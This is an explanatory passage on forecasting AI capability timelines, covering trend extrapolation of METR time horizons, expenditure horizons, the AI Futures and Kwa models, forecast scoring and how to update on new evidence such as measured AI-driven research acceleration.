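The actual score of 174 is inside the random walk's interval, with about a 7% chance of a result at least that high. Epoch AI's straight line gave nearly the same forecast because the horizon was only five months. By 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's interval is 10 points wide and the random walk's is 14, and the difference keeps growing after that. The random walk's one-year forecast has a margin of 10 points either way, or roughly eight months of progress. Part of the measured volatility is error in the scores, which does not accumulate over time, so the random walk's intervals are probably somewhat too wide over short periods.

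Hindcasting also works for AI capability scores, as Epoch AI's test shows, but only over short horizons. The reasoning trend is about two years old, so nobody can check a five-year forecast based on it. The settings used for hardware do not transfer to these scores. Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63 matches errors in forecasts of yearly costs and has no known relevance to scores that change every few weeks. Their relation between drift and volatility does not apply either, because both describe changes in the logarithm of a cost.

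The formula also wrongly assumes that shocks are normally distributed, which would allow a frontier to fall when it never does. This matters most over a few weeks, when the formula assigns substantial probability to an impossible decline. Over a year, the drift is large enough that the problem nearly disappears. The assumption that the unit stays the same is a more serious problem, because no statistical formula can predict how METR's next set of tasks will change the slope. One precaution is to forecast each measure separately, using scores from only one version at a time.

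### Measuring ability in dollars

In a note on METR's website, its researchers propose an alternative that uses a more stable unit. They define an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The expenditure horizon addresses two weaknesses of the time horizon. Scoring an agent only as pass or fail discards most of the information about how well it did, whereas an expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement. The time horizon also does not specify how much an agent may spend on computing, and this spending makes a large difference to what recent models can do. An expenditure horizon counts the cost of the agent's tokens, the experiments and the human labour.

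METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors said that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave six agents the record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let them spend heavily on improving it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

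An agent that finds a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more would have a horizon of $3,000 if people would need to spend that much to match it. If human work actually costs twice what METR estimated, the horizon becomes $6,000 while the improvement stays at 1.2%. The dollar figure is therefore less certain than the comparison between agents. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But reaching the same improvements for less money would not have changed the horizons much, because the agents ran out of useful ideas.

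These results cover one problem and a handful of models, so they do not yet form a trend. Once one agent has found the easy improvements, an equally good agent that starts from its work gets a shorter horizon, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. A developer could also train a model on this contest. The measure works only while agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do. An agent that beats human experts at every budget has no expenditure horizon, so the series would end just as AI became able to take over this kind of research.

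## Turning a capability trend into a date

A forecaster can turn a capability trend into a date by naming the score that counts as the event. If the score grows exponentially, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value).

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long. Since log₂ 13.9 = 3.8, the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach a month. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate, this takes about 27 months, until spring 2028. At four months per doubling, which is closer to the recent pace, it takes 15 months, until spring 2027.

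The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Reaching a month of work takes 5.1 doublings from the low end but only 1.3 from the high end. At four months per doubling, that is a wait of 20 months from the low end or five from the high end.

### Why the late tail is long

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 gives the doubling time a median of five months and a 90% range of 2.5 to 10 months. The forecaster sets the threshold at 167 hours, with a 90% range of a factor of eight either way to cover uncertainty in both the threshold and the starting value. The threshold is 3.8 doublings away, and because a factor of eight is three doublings, the 90% range is 0.8 to 6.8 doublings. Multiplying random draws of the doubling time and the number of doublings gives a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within 6 months, 50% within 18 months and 90% within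 39 months.

The late side of this distribution is almost twice as wide as the early side, because slower growth delays the date more than faster growth brings it forward. The 3.8 doublings take 19 months longer if the doubling time is ten months instead of five, but only 9.5 months less if it is 2.5 months.

A later slowdown lengthens the tail further. If every doubling time becomes twice as long after the first two years, the 10% and 50% dates do not change, but the 90% date moves from 39 months to 54. Such a slowdown is plausible because developers cannot keep raising their spending on chips at the present rate.

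Professional forecasts have the same shape. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is by AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI that automates its own development. The model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the 10th percentile for its arrival in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that a year of disappointing progress could make the forecast less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over later years in which computing and staff grow more slowly.

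### Which score counts?

Forecasters have to judge for themselves how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace a team of programmers, because the trend doesn't show this. For the original *AI 2027* forecast, Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks and Lifland chose ten years, both at 80% reliability. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo used three years in December 2025, then lowered it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

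Since these thresholds require 80% reliability, the starting value must as well. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. From there the waits are:

| Threshold | Forecaster | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Jurkovic, 2025 | 6.0 | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, 2026 | 9.0 | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |
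| 3 years | Kokotajlo, 2025 | 10.6 | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 10 years | Lifland, 2025 | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |

The choice of threshold matters about as much as the choice of doubling time, and no past data can settle it.

Other measures have the same problem. AI Futures Project calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion in late 2025, would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year. That is most of the world's output, but nobody knows what revenue would correspond to an AI that can do almost everything.

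### From benchmark tasks to real work

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how far benchmarks overstate what an AI can do at work. Models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

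A factor of 33 is five doublings. If that factor stays constant, a forecaster who cares about real work should add 20 months to the date at four months per doubling, or 35 months at seven. Much of the gap may exist because METR times people who are new to the code, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would account for 3.3 of the five doublings.

If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the forecaster needs a separate, slower trend for real work instead of a fixed delay. A month-long task is 9.3 doublings from 16 minutes, which would take about three years if each doubling takes four months and five and a half years if each takes seven. But a company's research can speed up before an AI can work alone for a month, because its researchers can divide the work into shorter tasks. How much the month-long threshold matters depends on whether the milestone is full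 automation or faster research.

### Doublings that get easier

The crossing formula assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a share s, then n doublings take

T₀ · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s.

As n grows, this approaches T₀/s but never exceeds it. With the *AI 2027* values of 4.5 months and 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Researchers have fitted the same hyperbola to the long history of computing, and it also reaches infinity at a finite date, which is impossible.

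On this curve, the threshold hardly matters. With a first doubling of four months, the wait falls from 2.0 years to 1.6 for Jurkovic's six-week threshold, and from 4.1 years to 2.4 for Lifland's ten-year threshold. The starting point also matters little. When a Reddit user reran the *AI 2027* simulation with the initial horizon cut by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

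### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI 2027*'s successor, the AI Futures Model, does not extend the time horizon directly through calendar time. It links the horizon to effective compute, so that a slowdown in chips or a speed-up in research changes the date. Each simulation runs as follows:

1. Project the leading company's computing power and number of human researchers. Both eventually grow more slowly than now.
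2. Estimate how much research they produce. This depends on coding, on computing power for experiments, and on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.
3. Convert the research into better algorithms, allowing for the fact that good ideas get harder to find.
4. Multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.
5. Convert effective compute into a time horizon using METR's trend. The Automated Coder arrives when the horizon reaches the threshold.
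6. Let the improved AI do more of the coding and choose better experiments, then return to step 2.

The model has 33 parameters, some estimated from data and many from intuition, and uses Monte Carlo simulation to account for their uncertainty. After the Automated Coder, it models the progression to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers redundant, and then to superintelligence.

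The feedback in step 6 does not guarantee an explosion. With Lifland's median values, once AI does all the research, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of speedup. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the others, growth in computing power can still keep progress fast.

The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than new evidence. The older model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, with no diminishing returns. It also left out computing power for experiments and contained a programming error that exaggerated the help from early AI systems.

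The blogger and computational physicist titotal had already run this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

### What happens without the easing

titotal's main objection was to the shrinking doubling times. The *AI 2027* simulations fixed the 10% figure without any range around it, although few inputs affected the date more. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

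The AI Futures Model lets users change this input. A commenter on titotal's critique removed the easing, so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, and the model then forecast the Automated Coder for 2042, more than a decade later than the published medians. Kokotajlo made the same change with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than before. With a doubling time of four months he got 2030. The effect therefore depends on the other inputs, especially the current doubling time, but in December 2025 the assumption made the forecast at least several years earlier.

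AI Futures Project makes the assumption mainly because it expects some future AI to outperform people on tasks of every length. On a scale that compares AI with people, that AI's horizon would be infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. The *AI 2027* forecast also argues that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from a one-day task to a two-day task may require more new skills.

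titotal replied that a horizon of a thousand years would already be extraordinary without being infinite, and that AI models have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than long ones. There is also a gap in the first argument. Even if the curve must eventually bend, that does not establish that it bends before the Automated Coder arrives, or that each doubling is 10% shorter.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against treating the faster growth of METR's horizons since 2024 as evidence for the assumption, because other benchmarks had sped up too and a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning could explain all of the speedups. titotal noted that METR's plain exponential had held up for most of a year after publication, while the faster curve from *AI 2027* had not. The data available at that point supported using the exponential as a default while assigning some probability to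 acceleration.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa tried to avoid the problem by leaving time horizons out. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that the easing parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the larger model. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin that parameter down. His own model has two equations:

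dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β),

f = σ(v · (ln(C·S) − ln E)).

S is algorithmic efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C the computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the logistic function. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the human effort on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing contribute, β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

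A rough version needs only the second equation. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The logit, ln(f / (1 − f)), has to rise from −0.51 to 4.60 for f to reach 99%, an increase of 5.11.
2. Effective compute must therefore grow by a factor of e^(5.11 × 2.85), or about two million.
3. Kwa's starting rates are 2.6-fold a year for computing and fivefold for algorithms, which multiply to 13-fold.
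4. At that rate, two-million-fold growth takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031.

The full model's median is in 2032. The model includes faster research from automation, but diminishing returns and slower growth in computing after 2029 largely offset it. The range for 1/v matters more. The low end, 1.5, moves the rough date to early 2029, and the high end, 4.2, moves it to mid-2034.

Kwa assumed that doublings do not get easier, that AI never does every task, and that automating one task cannot make up for a shortage of labour on another. These assumptions delay the date, but Kwa's model still predicts near-complete automation only about two years after Lifland's unadjusted median for the Automated Coder. Short forecasts therefore do not depend entirely on accelerating horizons.

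The spread of Kwa's dates is less trustworthy than the median. His parameters are educated guesses with hard upper and lower limits, and the program draws them independently, which keeps very late dates rare. No one can test the model on older data either, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### Four forecasts in under a year

AI Futures Project's medians moved steadily earlier after the new model came out:

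| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes to a harder one partway down the table, so the overall shift is larger than it looks. The August and November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

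AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's new tasks and models. Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four months and lowered the threshold from three years to one year. In the simple formula, starting from four hours, these changes shorten the wait from 58 months to 36. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the formula captures most of the change in the larger model.

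In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted part of the criticism of time horizons. They wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that disagreements about acceleration led to vastly different predictions. They preferred to use coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially.

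Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. He also estimated that the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model uses an uplift of 32 as the threshold, which adds less than four months. Thresholds for the time horizon differ by more than six doublings, so extrapolating uplift instead removes much of the uncertainty about the threshold.

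It adds uncertainty about the starting value because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same threshold is 6.6 doublings away, which makes the date a year later.

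### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

The November revision followed METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 90% speed-up is 72%.

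Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They tried several ways to extend the new evidence to a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
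| Extend the rise in research speed-up per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree closely, but they rely on much the same information from one company. The first keeps only a small fraction of the simulations, so any error in the 1.7 figure directly affects the date. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to threefold. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold, and the low end would lead to a much smaller revision.

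METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, AI would account for less of it. Their analysis could be compatible with METR's finding about training compute if the extra money went into experiments and staff.

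In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what the estimate implies for individual researchers. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that the required productivity gain is roughly tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelvefold.

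The match depends on how much labour matters. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, and making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take a 75-fold gain in labour. At the top of his ranges, the gain needed is about 14-fold. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed in February, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

METR's finding supports the feedback in the AI Futures Model much more directly than it supports easier doublings. The feedback is that AI-assisted research makes effective compute grow faster. Easier doublings, the disputed assumption, concern how much the horizon lengthens for a given gain in effective compute. A forecaster can accept the finding, keep the plain exponential link between effective compute and the horizon, and still get a much earlier date than the same model gave in 2025.

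How much earlier is a matter of judgement, even among people who accept the evidence. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. The blogger would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

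## Scoring forecasts and combining them with judgement

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues up to a year ahead, and we can now score many of those forecasts because the outcomes are known. Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will take over AI research.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if 90% of their 90% intervals contain the outcome, and if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Very wide intervals will contain most outcomes, so a good forecast must also be sharp, meaning it puts most of its probability in a narrow range. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten 90% intervals will miss with two or more of them about a quarter of the time.

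The logarithmic score measures calibration and sharpness together:

score = −ln f(x),

where x is the outcome and f(x) is the probability density that the forecast gave it. Lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, f(x) is the probability of the answer that turned out to be right. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.61 for saying 70%, 0.69 for saying 50% and 0.76 for saying 90%.

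If the forecast for the logarithm of a quantity is normal, with median ln m and standard deviation s, the score is

ln s + 0.92 + (ln x − ln m)² / (2s²).

The first term rewards sharpness, and the last penalises a miss more heavily when the forecast was sharper. Suppose two people forecast a time horizon, both with a median of 20 hours. One gives a 90% interval of 13 to 30 hours (s = 0.25), and the other gives 5 to 80 hours (s = 0.84).

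| Outcome | Score of narrow forecast | Score of wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40 hours | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 80 hours | 15.3 | 2.1 |

The narrow forecast scores higher if the outcome is within a factor of about 1.5 of 20 hours. If the outcome is 40 hours, the wide forecast scores 2.4 higher because it gave that outcome 11 times as much probability density.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

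In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives about 47, so her median was closer to the slower trend. METR's staff had similar expectations. Nikola of METR polled about a dozen colleagues when the record was still lower, and on average they gave a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32. A log-normal distribution with those two probabilities has a median of 22 hours.

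Within weeks Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours with ten months to go. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She added that very long projects usually divide into shorter pieces, so an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger ones. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if that could be measured.

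The latest result is between her two figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, or 40 hours. If that is still the figure at the end of the year, the January median will have been too low by a factor of 1.7, and the February guess too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since January, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

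Cotra also forecast a top ECI score of 169. The record was then 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so extrapolating that trend gives the same figure. The top score in November was 174, about four months of progress above both.

### Surveys and tournaments

A larger test comes from a survey that asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

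| Quantity | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55%, then 72% after OpenAI announced o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

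The benchmark medians were mostly good, with a large miss only on Cybench. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low. Calibration depends on each person's intervals, so it can't be judged from the medians.

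The survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. Three ratings rose, and the median forecasts had given those rises probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. The average logarithmic score of these forecasts is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time, although three questions is a very small sample.

Specialists have not clearly beaten good general forecasters. A 2022 tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, not all of which were about AI. Both groups did badly on one prominent question, when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given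 a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which give logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5.

Experts in a newer panel were similarly surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI met that condition in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline.

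The same panel's forecasts can be compared directly with a trend line. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Starting from 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months gives 6.4. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In this case and in Cotra's, the forecasts stayed close to the older, slower trend after a faster one had appeared in the data.

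### Why forecasts of distant milestones differ

In that survey, the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, whereas AI Futures Project expects AI to make human AI researchers redundant in 2027. Much of the gap of about 20 years arises because the forecasters were answering different questions, rather than because they disagreed about the evidence.

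To count as AGI in the survey, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that it has passed this test. An AI could take over AI research and still fail because of a single occupation. Forecasts can depend heavily on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

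The forecasts also assume different things. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Under that assumption, experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so someone who thinks a slowdown likely could accept its model and still expect a later date.

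Forecasters also disagree about how much benchmark progress carries over to other work. In METR's test of whether models can design useful AI evaluations, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" but still did not produce a usable design. A year earlier, according to Faisal, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Readers could take this as fast progress or as evidence that AI still lacks the skill. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, so scores cannot be used alone to determine how far there is to go.

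Some of the disagreement is about the trend itself. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in autumn 2027 even if each takes seven months. Different definitions of AGI cannot explain the gap between these forecasts and the extrapolation. Short-term accuracy has not settled who is right about the longer term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected it later.

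### Mixing two growth rates

A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold can keep both, with a weight on each:

f(x) = w · f₁(x) + (1 − w) · f₂(x).

*METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year now, compared with threefold before 2024. Past accuracy can help to set the weights. The logarithmic score makes this easy, because each model's new weight is proportional to

old weight × e^(−score).

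Starting from 4.8 hours in November 2025, a slow model with threefold annual growth predicts 14 hours a year later, and a fast model with tenfold growth predicts 48. Each forecast is assigned a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm, so its 90% range extends a factor of about three either way. If the outcome is 40 hours, the slow model scores 1.63 and the fast one 0.60, where lower is better. The evidence then favours the fast model by e^1.03, or 2.8 to one, and equal starting weights become 26% for the slow model and 74% for the fast one. This comparison unfairly favours the tenfold rate, because analysts estimated it partly from that same year, but the eightfold rate already visible in 2025 gives the same weights.

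Rounding those to one quarter and three quarters gives a forecast for November 2027:

| | Threefold | Tenfold | Mixture | One averaged rate (7.4-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 hours | 400 hours | 310 hours | 300 hours |
| 90% range | 38 to 380 | 130 to 1,270 | 64 to 1,150 | 94 to 940 |
| Chance of less than 100 hours | 40% | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| Chance of at least a work month (167 hours) | 32% | 89% | 75% | 79% |

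Averaging the two growth rates gives almost the same median as the mixture but halves the forecast probability of a disappointing year. The difference between the two methods grows with the horizon, because the medians of the two forecasts being combined differ by a factor of 11 after two years.

Forecasters can add expert judgement as another component. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a mixture of the whole panel's forecasts has a standard deviation √2 times a typical expert's, so using a single expert's interval leaves out much of the uncertainty.

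A forecaster with a long record can also correct systematic over- or underconfidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Phan and colleagues used this kind of recalibration to cut an AI system's Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Too few forecasts of AI milestones have resolved for this to work well yet, which is also a good reason to keep the weights fairly equal.

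### The chance that the trend breaks

The mixture formula also handles a trend that may break if the weight on the new trend is the probability of a break. Past breaks give a first estimate of that probability. METR's record covers about seven years and includes one clear change of pace, in 2024. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary year with a break and one without, which gives (1 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 22% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in three years is 53%. This is only a starting point, which the forecaster can adjust for known causes of a break, such as a shortage of money for chips. If the forecaster has already put 25% on threefold growth in case the old trend returns, adding another probability for that return would count it twice.

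Breaks can also speed progress up. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. The top of Greenblatt's range barely reaches the bottom of METR's interval.

Giving a little weight to a very wide distribution protects against breaks that nobody has thought of. If the narrow forecaster in the earlier example had put 10% on the wide forecast, an outcome of 80 hours would have scored 4.4 instead of 15.3. With an outcome of 22 hours, the added weight would have worsened the score by less than 0.1.

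### What one new model should change

How far a new result should move a forecast depends on how accurate the measurement is. If the forecast has standard deviation s₁ and the measurement s₂, both in logarithms, the estimate should move towards the measurement by a share

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²).

Suppose a forecaster expected Opus 4.6 to have a horizon of 6.5 hours, with s₁ = 0.35. METR's estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, has an s₂ of about 0.64. The share is 23%, so the forecaster's estimate rises only to 7.5 hours. If the forecaster had been twice as uncertain, it would rise to 9 hours.

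Three more doublings at 3.5 months each, which would take until the end of 2026, would raise 7.5 hours to 60 and 12 hours to 96. Cotra's revised guess therefore depended either on taking the measurement at face value and assuming a fast trend, or on support from her other evidence, such as the long tasks the model had solved.

Even an accurate result should change the estimated level more than the growth rate. The random walk's median forecast of the ECI for November 2026 was 168.7, and the record was 174. If that score is accurate, the starting point for the next forecast rises by the full 5.3 points, but the drift rises only from 14.9 to 17.3 points a year.

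Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence about the rate of progress than one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a small update when Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat expectations, and a larger one when Opus 4.6 did so again. The absence of a surprise is also evidence. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the lack of unusually fast progress that year as a reason to lower the chance of full automation before 2028.

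Naming the test in advance helps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to predict that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, and called this a key thing to watch. METR's figure for the early version was about half that, which should have lowered Todd's probability of an acceleration. But METR later studied Anthropic and found an acceleration anyway, so one failed test should not have lowered that probability by much.

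### Correlated benchmarks

A strong new model usually raises many scores at once, because the same training improves many skills. If k benchmarks have surprises with correlation r between each pair, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. Suppose each result is twice as likely under fast growth as under slow growth. Treating the five as independent would multiply the odds of fast growth by 2⁵, or 32, but the right factor is about 2.3.

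The tasks within a benchmark can be related too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) notes that METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families. Two charts can also share a source. Todd contrasted a chart that put Mythos on trend with one that put it well ahead, and a reader pointed out that both used Anthropic's scores, one of them after conversion to Epoch AI's scale.

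Results from different kinds of source are less likely to share errors. Revenue, the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies, and benchmark scores could all be wrong, but probably for different reasons. In the 2025 survey, for instance, forecasters were nearly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue.

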